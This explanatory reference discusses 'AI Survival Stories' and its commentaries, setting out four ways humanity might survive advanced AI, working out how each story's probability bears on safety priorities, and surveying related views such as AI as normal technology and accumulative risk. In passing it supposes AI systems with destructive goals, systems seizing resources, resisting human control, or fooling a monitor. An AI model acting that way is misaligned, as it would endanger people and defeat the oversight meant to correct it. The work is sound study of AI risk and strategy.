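# How different AI survival stories recommend different safety priorities

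## Four ways humanity might survive advanced AI

AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, includes work on the worst case, in which AI destroys humanity or permanently deprives people of the power to direct their own lives. Researchers who take that possibility seriously disagree about what to do. Some try to give AI systems harmless goals, some build tools for monitoring systems and shutting them down, and others campaign for a halt to AI development. Each kind of work makes most sense given a particular expectation about how humanity will survive, and someone with a different expectation may have reason to neglect that work or even oppose it.

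The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, set out to make those expectations explicit. Their paper, which the journal *Philosophy of AI* published in 2025, starts from an argument with two premises:

1. AI systems will go on improving until they are extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

If both premises are true, AI will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must therefore reject at least one premise, and should have some idea why it is false. A survival story gives that reason. Premise 1 is false if people cannot build extremely powerful AI (technical plateau), or if they ban the research that would lead to it (restraint, which Cappelen and his co-authors call "cultural plateau"). Premise 2 is false if extremely powerful AI exists but has no goal that leads it to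 destroy humanity (alignment), or if it has such a goal but people reliably detect and disable it (oversight).

"Extremely powerful" here means able to threaten humanity's survival. The term might apply to millions of AI systems of roughly human ability that together run much of the economy and control many of the weapons, not only to a single superhuman mind.

Most earlier writing described how AI might destroy humanity, which sceptics could dismiss as speculation. Asking how humanity might survive requires optimists to speculate too. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes the same point in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, with a shorter list that has no equivalent of oversight: a technical obstacle, an alignment problem that turns out to be easy, or a moratorium. He argues that opponents of a moratorium are implicitly betting on the other two, and he would like them to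 say how confident they are.

By the end of 2025, *Philosophy of AI* had also published four commentaries on the paper and a reply. Rory Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that conflict between AI and people, like conflict between nation-states, need not end in destruction. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred (2025) explore in *Automation and its Discontents* how unrest over lost jobs could lead to a ban. Leonard Dung doubts that the list of stories is complete, and Kate Vredenburgh thinks the paper's idea of survival leaves something out.

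### What counts as survival

Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four bad outcomes. In extinction, no human life remains. In near-extinction, the human population falls drastically and stays low for thousands of years. In loss of autonomy, AI systems dominate so thoroughly that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. Loss of control is milder, since AI systems hold political power over humanity but may leave people much freedom in their private lives. Of the four outcomes, only loss of control counts as survival.

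A world under an AI government in which people live much as they did before is a success by this standard. If AI systems kept humanity in something like a wildlife refuge, people might have too little autonomy for the outcome to qualify. A small colony of refugees on Mars would not qualify if the human population stayed tiny for millennia. Cappelen and colleagues invite readers to substitute their own definitions and say that the choice makes no substantive difference to their arguments. But the definition does seem to matter for setting priorities. Someone who regards permanent rule by AI as a disaster in itself will find fewer alignment stories worth hoping for, and so has more reason to favour a ban.

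Vredenburgh objects that the definition ignores wellbeing. AI systems might take so much of the world's resources that people survive and keep their autonomy but live in misery, which she would put on a par with extinction. Replying to the commentaries, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne concede the omission but doubt that it changes the estimates much. If competition for resources gave AI systems a reason to push people down to subsistence, they ask, why would it not also give them a reason to push people below it? That is a fair answer if AI systems compete with people deliberately, but a weaker one if the misery arises gradually and unintentionally.

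For the argument to apply, the development of extremely powerful AI must play a real causal part in the outcome, a condition that Svarc states and the original paper leaves implicit. The argument would therefore exclude a nuclear war between the United States and China over leadership in AI if the war broke out before anyone had built such a system.

The time frame of a few thousand years makes every story less plausible. Neither an obstacle that holds up researchers for fifty years nor a treaty that collapses after a generation would last long enough. Cappelen and colleagues say that their challenges to the stories also apply over shorter periods, but a reader who cares mainly about the next century can reasonably be more hopeful about all four. Sterri and Skjelbred relax the requirement differently, by counting temporary moratoria as bans, because these give researchers time to make alignment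 or oversight work.

### Four pictures of the future

In a technical plateau, AI stops improving before it becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. AI companies might use up the world's stock of human writing, for example, and systems that learn from the output of other AI systems might get worse instead of better. Bigger computers might never produce an ability to make long-range plans, and generations of researchers might fail to find a fundamentally different design. AI would then remain only a useful tool. This story requires quite a strong claim, since it must rule out both AI that could destroy humanity on its own and AI that a terrorist group could use to do so. The main challenge is that recent progress, with so much talent and money behind it, suggests that AI will keep improving until it is extremely powerful.

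In a world of restraint, people could build such systems but do not. Governments sign a treaty modelled on the agreements against chemical weapons, inspectors track the specialised chips that large AI models require, and trying to build a more capable system eventually becomes taboo, much as human cloning is now. Existing AI might stay in use. Cappelen and colleagues also consider much harsher bans, on all machine learning or even on programming languages, because the line between permitted and forbidden AI is likely to be fuzzy. Restraint is difficult because AI development is a race that no competitor can stop alone and that each hopes to profit from.

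In the alignment story, AI systems far more capable than any human exist and could destroy humanity, but doing so serves none of their purposes, either as an end or as a means. They need not love people or share their morals. They might care only about abstruse mathematics, which they can pursue without bothering anyone, or they might leave Earth to explore space. "Alignment" also refers to the research that tries to bring this outcome about. The challenge is that powerful AI systems will probably come into conflict with people over scarce resources and over people's attempts to control them.

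In the oversight story, some AI systems have destructive goals, but people detect and stop them. Engineers understand a system's internal workings well enough to notice when its statements differ from what it represents as true. For example, if a system that runs a power grid starts preparing an attack, monitors flag it and an operator presses a shutdown button that the system cannot block. This has to work for every dangerous system for thousands of years. Safeguards must also become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful, yet every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human operator or a switch.

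Some futures don't fit this scheme well. People might upload their minds and merge with machines, which Cappelen and colleagues treat as a special case of alignment. Humanity might also survive by luck, if every AI attempt to destroy it fails, though such luck becomes less likely over millennia.

Dung points to the most serious omission, a world with many superhuman AI systems in which a good number have goals at odds with ours, but none can seize power because the others would stop it. This is an unusual case of oversight, since no person detects or disables any of the AI systems. It resembles the present situation among humans, none of whom can wipe out all the rest, and who find it hard to organise a large group to do so. Dung worries that people who haven't thought of this future will leave it out when they estimate the chance of survival, even if some definition technically covers it,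 and will therefore overestimate the danger.

Cappelen and colleagues accept that a balance among many AI systems could be a fifth story, and they regard their scheme as only one useful way of dividing up the future. They also note that this story is close to scalable oversight, in which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, and they doubt that their four stories, read generously, miss much. Still, a fifth story could bring its own priorities. If safety depended on a balance among rivals, keeping any single system or company from getting far ahead would presumably matter a great deal, and none of the four original stories makes that the main priority.

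### Stories as layers of safety

Cappelen and colleagues arrange the four stories as layers in safety engineers' Swiss cheese model. Each protection against an accident is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up, so humanity survives if any one layer holds.

How reassuring this is depends on whether the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safety techniques, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If they all fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of total failure is still one in ten, so the other nine techniques add nothing. The paper is about technical alignment methods, but the arithmetic applies equally to survival stories,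 and there is reason to expect some overlap between their failures. An AI system in strategic conflict with humanity is already an alignment failure, and it will also be harder to oversee.

The layers come in a fixed order: technical plateau, restraint, alignment, oversight. Cappelen and colleagues judge each one on the supposition that the earlier ones have failed. They compare this to estimating the chances of a castaway whom either of two shipping companies might rescue. If both send a boat, people can argue about which company saved him, but his chances depend only on how likely the first is to send a boat and how likely the second is to send one if the first does not. Likewise, if humanity banned a technology that science could never have delivered, it makes no difference which story gets the credit. Because each layer is judged this way, they can multiply the chances of failure to estimate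 the risk of doom.

The later layers are harder to believe in than they may first appear, because each has to be judged assuming the earlier ones failed. Judging oversight means supposing that AI became extremely powerful, that no ban held, and that the systems turned out to have dangerous goals. It is much easier to judge whether monitoring works on today's systems.

### What each story recommends

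Cappelen and colleagues therefore argue that the best strategy for making AI safe depends on which survival stories are most likely and on how much people can change the likelihood of each. A technical plateau might be quite probable and still call for almost no work against extinction, because nobody would have to enforce a limit set by science. A less probable story could deserve far more effort if that effort would make it substantially more likely.

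| Survival story | What it recommends |
|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Reduce lesser harms, such as malfunctions, misinformation and people's growing dependence on machines |
| Restraint | Work for a lasting ban on dangerous AI research, using accidents to win support for it |
| Alignment | Invest in alignment research, and cooperate with AI systems so that they have reason to coexist with people |
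| Oversight | Build tools to detect and disable dangerous systems, and try hard to prevent accidents |

Cooperation with AI could go as far as granting AI systems rights, on the theory that they are more likely to fight back if people try to dominate them. Cappelen and colleagues even suggest investing in the space industry, since more room and resources would leave people and AI with less to compete for.

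Even a government or donor with enough money to fund all four rows of the table would find that some of them interfere with one another. Preventing accidents is good for oversight, but it may also remove the shocks that would have moved governments to impose a ban. Oversight also requires tools for watching and switching off the same systems that people are supposed to treat as partners in the alignment story.

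The table has no row for the possibility that every survival story will fail. In that case, Cappelen and colleagues note, the best people can do is delay humanity's destruction, so they should prefer slow progress in AI to fast.

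## From beliefs about survival to priorities

Deciding what to work on takes more than a belief about which survival story is most likely. It also requires judging how much the work can change that story's probability and how it will affect the other three. Cappelen and colleagues' method for estimating the risk of doom can put all these considerations on one scale, although they use it only to estimate that risk.

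### The value of an extra point

Write s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ for the chances of a technical plateau, restraint, alignment and oversight, each on the supposition that the earlier stories have failed. The risk of doom, D, is then

D = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

With even chances throughout, D is one in sixteen, or 6.25%. The calculations that follow are this reference's own, on the paper's numbers.

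Suppose some piece of work raises one story's chance, sᵢ, by a small amount a and leaves the others alone. The factor (1 − sᵢ) shrinks by a, and the other three factors, whose product is D/(1 − sᵢ), stay the same. So D falls by

aD/(1 − sᵢ)

The derivative of D with respect to sᵢ is −D/(1 − sᵢ). For a given person and a given gain, a and D are the same whichever story the work improves. Only the denominator differs, and it is smallest for the story most likely to succeed, so an equal gain lowers D the most in that story.

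Adding the same number of percentage points to a layer's reliability helps most when that layer is the likeliest survival story. Making a layer more reliable saves humanity only in futures where all the other layers fail. Improving a weaker layer more often makes no difference, because the likeliest story would have saved humanity anyway. For example, raising a story's probability from 50% to 55% cuts its chance of failure by a tenth, while raising it from 10% to 15% cuts that chance by only an eighteenth. D shrinks by the same fraction in each case.

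Two imaginary characters from the paper show how this works. The "alignment fan" gives the four stories, in order, chances of .1, .2, .5 and .4, which makes D .216. The "cultural plateau fan", or restraint fan, gives them .05, .3, .2 and .1, which makes D .4788. The table shows, for each story, how much D would fall if that story's chance rose by five percentage points.

| Survival story | Alignment fan's chance | Cut in D (points) | Restraint fan's chance | Cut in D (points) |
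|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 1.20 | 5% | 2.52 |
| Restraint | 20% | 1.35 | 30% | 3.42 |
| Alignment | 50% | 2.16 | 20% | 2.99 |
| Oversight | 40% | 1.80 | 10% | 2.66 |

Each character gains most from improving the story they already favour. But the restraint fan gains more than the alignment fan from a five-point improvement in any story, including alignment, because the restraint fan expects the other layers to fail together more often.

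The restraint fan also has less reason to be choosy, because the best row is worth less than 1.4 times the worst, compared with 1.8 times for the alignment fan. Cappelen and colleagues also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives every story a probability between 5% and 25%. (They put this person's risk of doom at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32%.) For this person, an extra point in one story can never be worth more than about 1.3 times an extra point in another. So when every story looks unlikely, it matters much more which stories people can change than which is most likely.

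### A measure that helps one and harms the other

The work considered so far has improved one story without affecting the others. But a measure could also add five points to oversight and remove five from restraint. Monitoring could do this by preventing accidents that might have provoked a ban.

For the alignment fan, restraint drops to .15 and oversight rises to .45, so D becomes .9 × .85 × .5 × .55, or about .210, slightly better than before. For the restraint fan, restraint drops to .25 and oversight rises to .15, so D becomes .95 × .75 × .8 × .85, or about .485, slightly worse than before. The alignment fan should therefore support the measure and the restraint fan should oppose it, even though both want humanity to survive and agree on exactly what the measure does.

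In general, a measure that adds a to story i and takes b from story j lowers the risk of doom if

a/(1 − sᵢ) > b/(1 − sⱼ)

This test is slightly too strict for large changes, because D also falls by a small amount that depends on a times b. An exact calculation shows that the alignment fan should accept losing five points of restraint in return for more than about 3.5 points of oversight, while the restraint fan should want more than six.

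If a and b are equal, the condition reduces to sᵢ > sⱼ, so an even trade is worth making when the story it helps is more likely than the story it hurts. The condition doesn't depend on D or the other two stories. People can therefore agree about a measure even when their estimates of the risk of doom are far apart. They can also share an estimate and disagree about the measure. For example, if the alignment fan swapped the chances of restraint and oversight, D would still be .216, but the same measure would now raise it to about .219.

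### What a point costs

A point of one story may be much harder to gain than a point of another. Suppose the alignment fan has a budget that would buy either five more points of alignment or ten more points of restraint. The five points of alignment would cut D by 2.16 percentage points and the ten points of restraint would cut it by 2.7, so the alignment fan should spend the budget on restraint. Eight points of restraint would cut D as much as the five points of alignment. Someone can therefore believe firmly in alignment and still have good reason to campaign for a ban.

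Costs might differ this much simply because some fields are more crowded. An August 2026 essay, *FAQ: Isn’t AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, uses this argument as part of its case for work on the genetic enhancement of human intelligence. It asks whether a newcomer would do more good as the 3,000th person in AI safety, the 300th in AI regulation or the third in human intelligence amplification. It also points out that people usually choose a field without checking how many others already have. If everyone correctly believes one field matters most, they may all crowd into it and leave the second most important field nearly empty.

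However, effort may raise a story's probability least when the story is close to hopeless. Suppose a given budget raises the odds of whichever story it goes to by a tenth. It would lift alignment from 50% to about 52.4%, but a technical plateau only from 10% to about 10.9%. For the alignment fan, spending the budget on alignment would cut D by about 1 percentage point, and spending it on a plateau would cut D by about 0.2. The reduction from alignment is almost five times as large, whereas it would be less than twice as large if the budget raised either story's probability by the same number of percentage points. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and it probably varies from story to story.

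The rule about backing the likeliest story applies when any one of the alternatives would be enough, but it reverses for requirements that must all hold. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions on which Google's April 2025 safety plan depends, and warns that the plan fails if any one of them does. Eight independent conditions with a 90% chance each would all hold only about 43% of the time. Raising the chance of one such condition by a fixed amount helps most when that condition is the least likely. If a story depends on two independent conditions with chances of 90% and 60%, adding five percentage points to the first raises the story's chance by 3 points, while adding five to the second raises it by 4.5. So someone who has settled on the likeliest story should then look for the least likely condition it depends on.

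### Guesses and tangled effects

Every probability in these calculations is a guess. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, gives reasons to distrust such guesses. In a large survey, AI experts disagreed widely, and their answers changed with the wording of the questions. In a tournament, skilled forecasters and subject experts debated the risk of extinction from AI for months, and neither group changed the other's views much. There is also no record of similar events on which to base a starting estimate.

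Uncertainty affects some conclusions less than others. A person judging an even trade between restraint and oversight needs to know only which is likelier. Estimating D requires all four chances, and errors in them multiply. But the sizes of a and b are also guesses, and they may be the least reliable ones, because it is harder to say how much one monitoring tool would change the chance of a ban than to say how likely a ban is.

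One act may also shift several stories at once. D should then be recalculated with all the new chances, and small side effects can determine whether it rises or falls. On the restraint fan's estimates, the measure that trades five points of restraint for five of oversight raises D, so it is bad. But if the same monitoring tools also helped researchers understand AI systems' goals, and so added one point to alignment, D would be about .4784, slightly below the original .4788, and the measure would be good. A person could easily miss an effect of that size.

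The order of the layers can also mislead. A monitor that performs well on today's cooperative systems may add almost nothing to s₄ if a hostile system could fool it. Work towards a ban that collapses after twenty years may not raise s₂ at all, but may still raise s₃ and s₄.

### Doom under a strategy, and doom postponed

In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues suggest that, for choosing a strategy, the risk of doom given that strategy may be more relevant than the overall risk. An overall estimate already includes assumptions about what people will do, and someone deciding what to do should not treat their own choice as settled.

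Suppose the restraint fan gives restraint a 30% chance because they think a big campaign for a ban is as likely as not, and that a ban has a 50% chance with the campaign and a 10% chance without it. If the other chances stay the same, D is about .34 with the campaign and .62 without, and the overall figure of .4788 is the average of the two. A donor able to launch the campaign should compare .34 with .62 rather than use the average. Keeping the money because the 30% suggests that restraint is doing quite well would be a particularly bad mistake.

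In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, which has strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort. In a conversation that Redwood Research published in January 2026, he put the overall risk at about 35%. The plans partly describe how much political will exists, so nobody can simply pick Plan A, and the safest plan is not necessarily the one most worth working on. Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D. In Plan C, a leading company uses a lead of a few months, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company works with little support.

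The other footnote is the advice to delay doom if every survival story fails. D has no term for delay, so a measure that postpones doom by ten years without making it less likely leaves D unchanged, though most people would think it worth something.

The value of a postponement depends on how far ahead one looks. If D is .4788, a ten-year postponement adds about 4.8 years, on average, to humanity's future. If 3,000 years of survival are at stake, lowering D by one percentage point adds roughly thirty years, so the postponement is worth about a sixth of a point. For someone who counts only the next hundred years, a point adds roughly one year, so the same postponement is worth nearly five points, more than any entry in the table. Cappelen and colleagues also note that advanced AI might protect humanity from other dangers, and that slower progress would postpone that protection.

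### Playing to your outs

Some people who think doom is very likely plan only for the futures in which their work could matter, which is usually called "playing to your outs". Jeffrey Ladish (2022) brought the phrase into the debate in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, after a conversation in which Eli Rose mentioned the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose by playing to limit the damage. It is better to work out which cards could still win the game, the "outs", and play as though one of them were coming, even if that is improbable.

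Ladish was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who thought humanity was very unlikely to survive and had proposed that it try to "die with dignity". Yudkowsky meant that humanity should raise its odds of survival as far as possible without expecting to succeed. Ladish saw no strategic difference between the two slogans but found his own much better for morale.

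The formula partly supports the argument for playing to one's outs. If work on oversight matters only when the first three stories fail, it makes sense to design it for that situation. A researcher who builds a monitor should imagine a hostile system, even if they hope for a friendly one. Ladish also distinguishes a comfortable improbability from something that has to work for humanity to survive. He thinks any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and that a person may reasonably work on one of them while doubting that the others will succeed.

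The essay on genetic enhancement uses the idea to defend a project that would, by its own account, be almost useless if AI able to take over the world arrived within fifteen years. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that such AI arrives and causes extinction. A rescue in forty years instead of fifty would still cut the risk of extinction by about one percentage point, or about five points if the yearly chance were 5%. The argument is careful in that it counts the futures in which the project comes too late, but it assumes that the rescue would work and would come on schedule.

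Yudkowsky objects that people do not stop at one convenient assumption. In his dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (MIRI, 2017), whenever one character meets a fact that would doom her project, she assumes it is false, since otherwise nothing she does will matter. After five such assumptions, each with an even chance of being true, she is planning for a future that has a one in thirty-two chance of happening. A commenter on Ladish's essay recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can make this kind of assumption about once before it becomes a bad idea.

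Other readers objected to the comparison with cards. A Magic player knows the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, so a person playing to the outs they can think of may wreck others they have missed. One reader expected that a hundred people following the advice without shared leadership would often undermine each other's work. Another observed that one of the outs may be that things are less bad than they look, in which case desperate play is usually worse than ordinary good play. *Success without dignity* lends some support to that last possibility, arguing that humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows. Ladish replied that finding outs is hard on any approach, and that in most futures where humanity survives, somebody will have found some and played to them.

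I think the danger to other people's outs is the most serious of these objections, and the measure that trades restraint for oversight shows why. Someone who plans only for futures in which restraint has already failed will see no harm in weakening it. If alignment has also failed in those futures, the measure cuts the restraint fan's risk of doom from 90% to 85%. But it also raises the probability of those futures from about 53% to 57%, and the overall risk goes up. The remedy is to design the work for the futures in which it would matter, and to decide whether to do it by its effect on D as a whole.

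## What to work on if AI stops improving

If AI reaches a technical plateau, Cappelen and colleagues recommend that safety researchers shift their focus from extinction to smaller harms, such as malfunctions, misinformation and "enfeeblement". Enfeeblement happens when people rely on machines so heavily that they lose abilities of their own.

Reducing misinformation doesn't change D in the formula for the risk of doom, because D counts only the destruction of humanity. Someone who cares only about extinction therefore has little reason to do this work, but everyone else has good reason, because the harms themselves may be large. Cappelen and colleagues use a separate word, "catastrophe", for cases in which AI kills millions of people or more. A technical plateau rules out AI that could destroy humanity, even if terrorists used it, but a group that used AI to design a virus might still kill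 ten million people.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, sets out the fullest policy programme based on a related view. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they expect diffusion to be slow, meaning that people and organisations will take time to adopt the technology and rearrange their work around it. They think their argument would hold even if research sped up enormously.

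Electricity is a precedent for slow adoption of AI. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Early figures for AI fit this pattern: in August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

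Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it predicted were ones a doctor had already spotted. Preventing such failures is typical of the safety work needed if AI plateaus, and it depends much more on better testing than on any theory of machine goals.

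Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control. A system has to perform reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, so a system that takes instructions too literally should fail early. Operators can audit systems, limit each one's access to what its task requires, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. This survival story is closer to oversight than to a technical plateau. It leads to priorities like those of a plateau because Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become much more capable than people working with AI's help, and so think ordinary engineering can control it. Inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and the decline of the free press then matter more to them than an AI takeover.

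"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the matter. The paper compares it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the question. It recommends that governments fund equivalent research on AI.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

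Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means building society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Export controls on chips, licences for building models and bans on open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) are forms of nonproliferation.

They doubt that controlling a model is enough to make it safe. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a fraudster, and the request may not show which. The better defences against fraud are email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. A company that sells synthetic DNA can also screen its orders, whether or not the buyer had help from AI.

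Restricting AI to a few companies could, in their view, make society more fragile. If thousands of products run on the same model, one flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms spread through copies of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relies on keeping AI scarce will also have few other defences when somebody leaks a model or a rival trains its own. Only employees of the favoured companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. And as training gets cheaper, governments would need ever harsher measures to keep the restrictions working.

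This argument is most convincing for software, where defenders can run the same bug-finding tools as attackers and know their own systems better. It is less convincing where an attack has to succeed only once and a defence takes years to build. It also depends on people being the main danger. If AI systems themselves might have destructive goals, every additional developer is another that inspectors have to watch and that has to agree to a ban.

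Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They say that open releases and stronger competition would help if AI is normal but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue such measures cautiously and stay ready to change course. Being ready to change course helps less with open releases than with most policies, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

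The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow economic change but thought AI's unpredictable new abilities justified extraordinary government action. They defended their programme the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, pointing out that they had never relied on slow diffusion to protect anyone from misuse. A criminal can use a new tool at once, even if a hospital may need years to reorganise itself around it. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the tool.

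They do not expect the change to be smooth by default, and they say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They allow that limiting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they think nonproliferation can gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, and AI has no comparable bottleneck. They would therefore put the effort into helping organisations that cannot defend themselves, for example with AI-assisted searches for weaknesses in their systems and rewards for outsiders who report them.

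A few months could be valuable if somebody used them well. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a model with strong hacking abilities so that they could repair their software before others had anything similar. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient. They acknowledge a greater difficulty for their programme: resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government has so far done little to build it. They see this as a reason to repair ordinary policymaking. Until that happens, a government may be choosing between restrictions and very little protection, so the case against restrictions is weaker than it would be if resilience were a ready alternative.

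### Dangers that build up slowly

Both the plateau story and the normal-technology view treat social harms as serious but survivable. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions that assumption in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which separates decisive risk from accumulative risk. In a decisive catastrophe, a very powerful system abruptly ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit Marvin Minsky with one example: an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, seizes the Earth's resources to build computers for the job. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions over the years until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

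Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2035 in which no single AI system needs to be extremely powerful. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed trust in the media, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automated trading has made markets unstable. Cyberattacks then cause widespread blackouts. Markets crash, rumours that people already half believed set off riots, and governments too busy with domestic problems to cooperate drift into wars.

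One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has always recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how Covid-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The example shows that a shock can travel quickly, but not that the world would fail to recover, since it did recover from the pandemic. Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis. Until somebody runs them, the scenario shows how such a collapse could happen, but not that it is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about many of the same harms but think they are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

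Vredenburgh uses the distinction to argue against the survival stories. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, people would keep installing existing AI in banks, courts, armies and power grids, and the danger could keep growing. She compares this to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. While most of them still had enough, a bank in trouble could borrow from the others, so no failure was alarming enough to prompt stricter rules. Then reserves fell past a tipping point, and a shock that the system would once have absorbed spread through it.

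Since there may be no useful warning before the tipping point, Vredenburgh recommends looking for the weakness directly. Central banks used stress tests much more after the 2008 crisis. In these tests, a regulator imagines a sudden shock, estimates its effect on a bank's assets, and checks whether the bank could still meet its requirements for capital and ready cash. In a similar test for AI, regulators might ask hospitals, payment companies and grid operators how they would cope if a model they all used failed for a week, or gave subtly wrong answers for a month before anyone noticed. The test could reveal that two organisations rely on the same backup.

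The comparison has limits. Banks have balance sheets, and regulators can say how much capital is too little, but nobody has an agreed measure of how much public trust a democracy needs or how many engineers must still know how to run a grid by hand. Vredenburgh says researchers need to do more work before they can measure such weaknesses. Tests of particular services look feasible much sooner than a test of society as a whole. Kasirzadeh's proposals also start small, with local and regional bodies that would monitor AI's effects much as environmental agencies monitor pollution.

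Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that their scheme already covers slow catastrophes. If fairly weak AI systems led to human extinction over hundreds of years, they say, that would not count as a technical plateau, because the systems would have been powerful enough to cause extinction. This protects the definition, but it also means that AI could stop improving completely and the world might still not be in a technical plateau, because even a slight danger adds up over thousands of years. If stalled AI left humanity with a one-in-a-thousand chance of irreversible collapse each year, the chance of lasting a thousand years would be only about 37%.

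The abilities of AI systems alone would not be enough to tell whether humanity was in this survival story, which supposedly requires little safety work. People would also have to know how those systems were changing the institutions around them, so they would need monitoring and stress tests just to find out.

### The cost of being wrong

A person can mistakenly count on a plateau and neglect the other three stories, or prepare for powerful AI that never arrives. Suppose someone is 90% sure of a technical plateau and otherwise shares the alignment fan's estimates. Their risk of doom is still .1 × .8 × .5 × .6, or 2.4%. With the restraint fan's estimates, it is about 5%. For this person, preparing is worthwhile if being caught unprepared would be more than nine times as bad as preparing unnecessarily. That condition seems easy to meet, since being unprepared could lead to human extinction,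 while unnecessary preparation wastes money.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. They think the probabilities have no sound basis, and that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable citizens can reject. Their strongest point is that we may not know whether a policy will raise or lower the risk, let alone by how much. Nonproliferation could make catastrophe more likely if it weakened society's other defences, and then it would not be like insurance. The nine-to-one test applies only to preparations that make powerful AI less dangerous.

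Safety measures also differ greatly in what we would lose by pursuing them if the danger never came. Alignment research would use money and talented people's time. A ban on AI able to destroy humanity would, in principle, lose us nothing if such AI were impossible. Any harm would come from the useful systems it blocked, since the line between safe and dangerous AI is fuzzy, and from the powers governments took to enforce it. Governments sometimes give up such powers. The United States once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

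Wrongly expecting a plateau is harder to correct than the opposite mistake. If institutions need decades to adapt to a technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, they may also need a long time to build safeguards against it. Someone who waits for clear proof that AI will not level off may start building safeguards only when they are already needed.

Some preparations are worth making whether or not AI stops improving. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of "no regret" policies includes early warning systems, compulsory reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Stress tests of essential services are also worthwhile, because a hostile AI system could exploit the same weaknesses that an accident could expose. Strict nonproliferation and unrestricted open release don't belong on the list, because each could do serious harm if its supporters are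 wrong about AI.

### An early plateau and a late one

AI was still improving in late 2026, including in software and mathematics. Even Kapoor and Narayanan, who argued against extraordinary measures in May 2026, agreed that language models had brought real improvements in finding software flaws.

Continued progress does not refute their view, which depends on how people use AI, not on how fast research moves. Two of their predictions offer a better test. In 2025 they wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If AI did either, their belief that ordinary engineering can keep people in control would be harder to defend.

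Progress since 2025 undermines any plan that assumed AI would stall at about that year's level. AI could still plateau later, but fewer safe levels remain at which it could stop. For example, if there are ten levels of ability, AI is equally likely to stop for good at any of them, and it can destroy humanity only from the sixth level up, then the chance of a technical plateau below that level is 50%. Once AI has passed the first three levels, only two of the remaining seven are safe, and the chance falls to about 29%. On this reasoning, work on the other stories also becomes more valuable. Each point added to restraint, alignment or oversight now cuts D by about 43% more than before, because humanity is more likely to need it.

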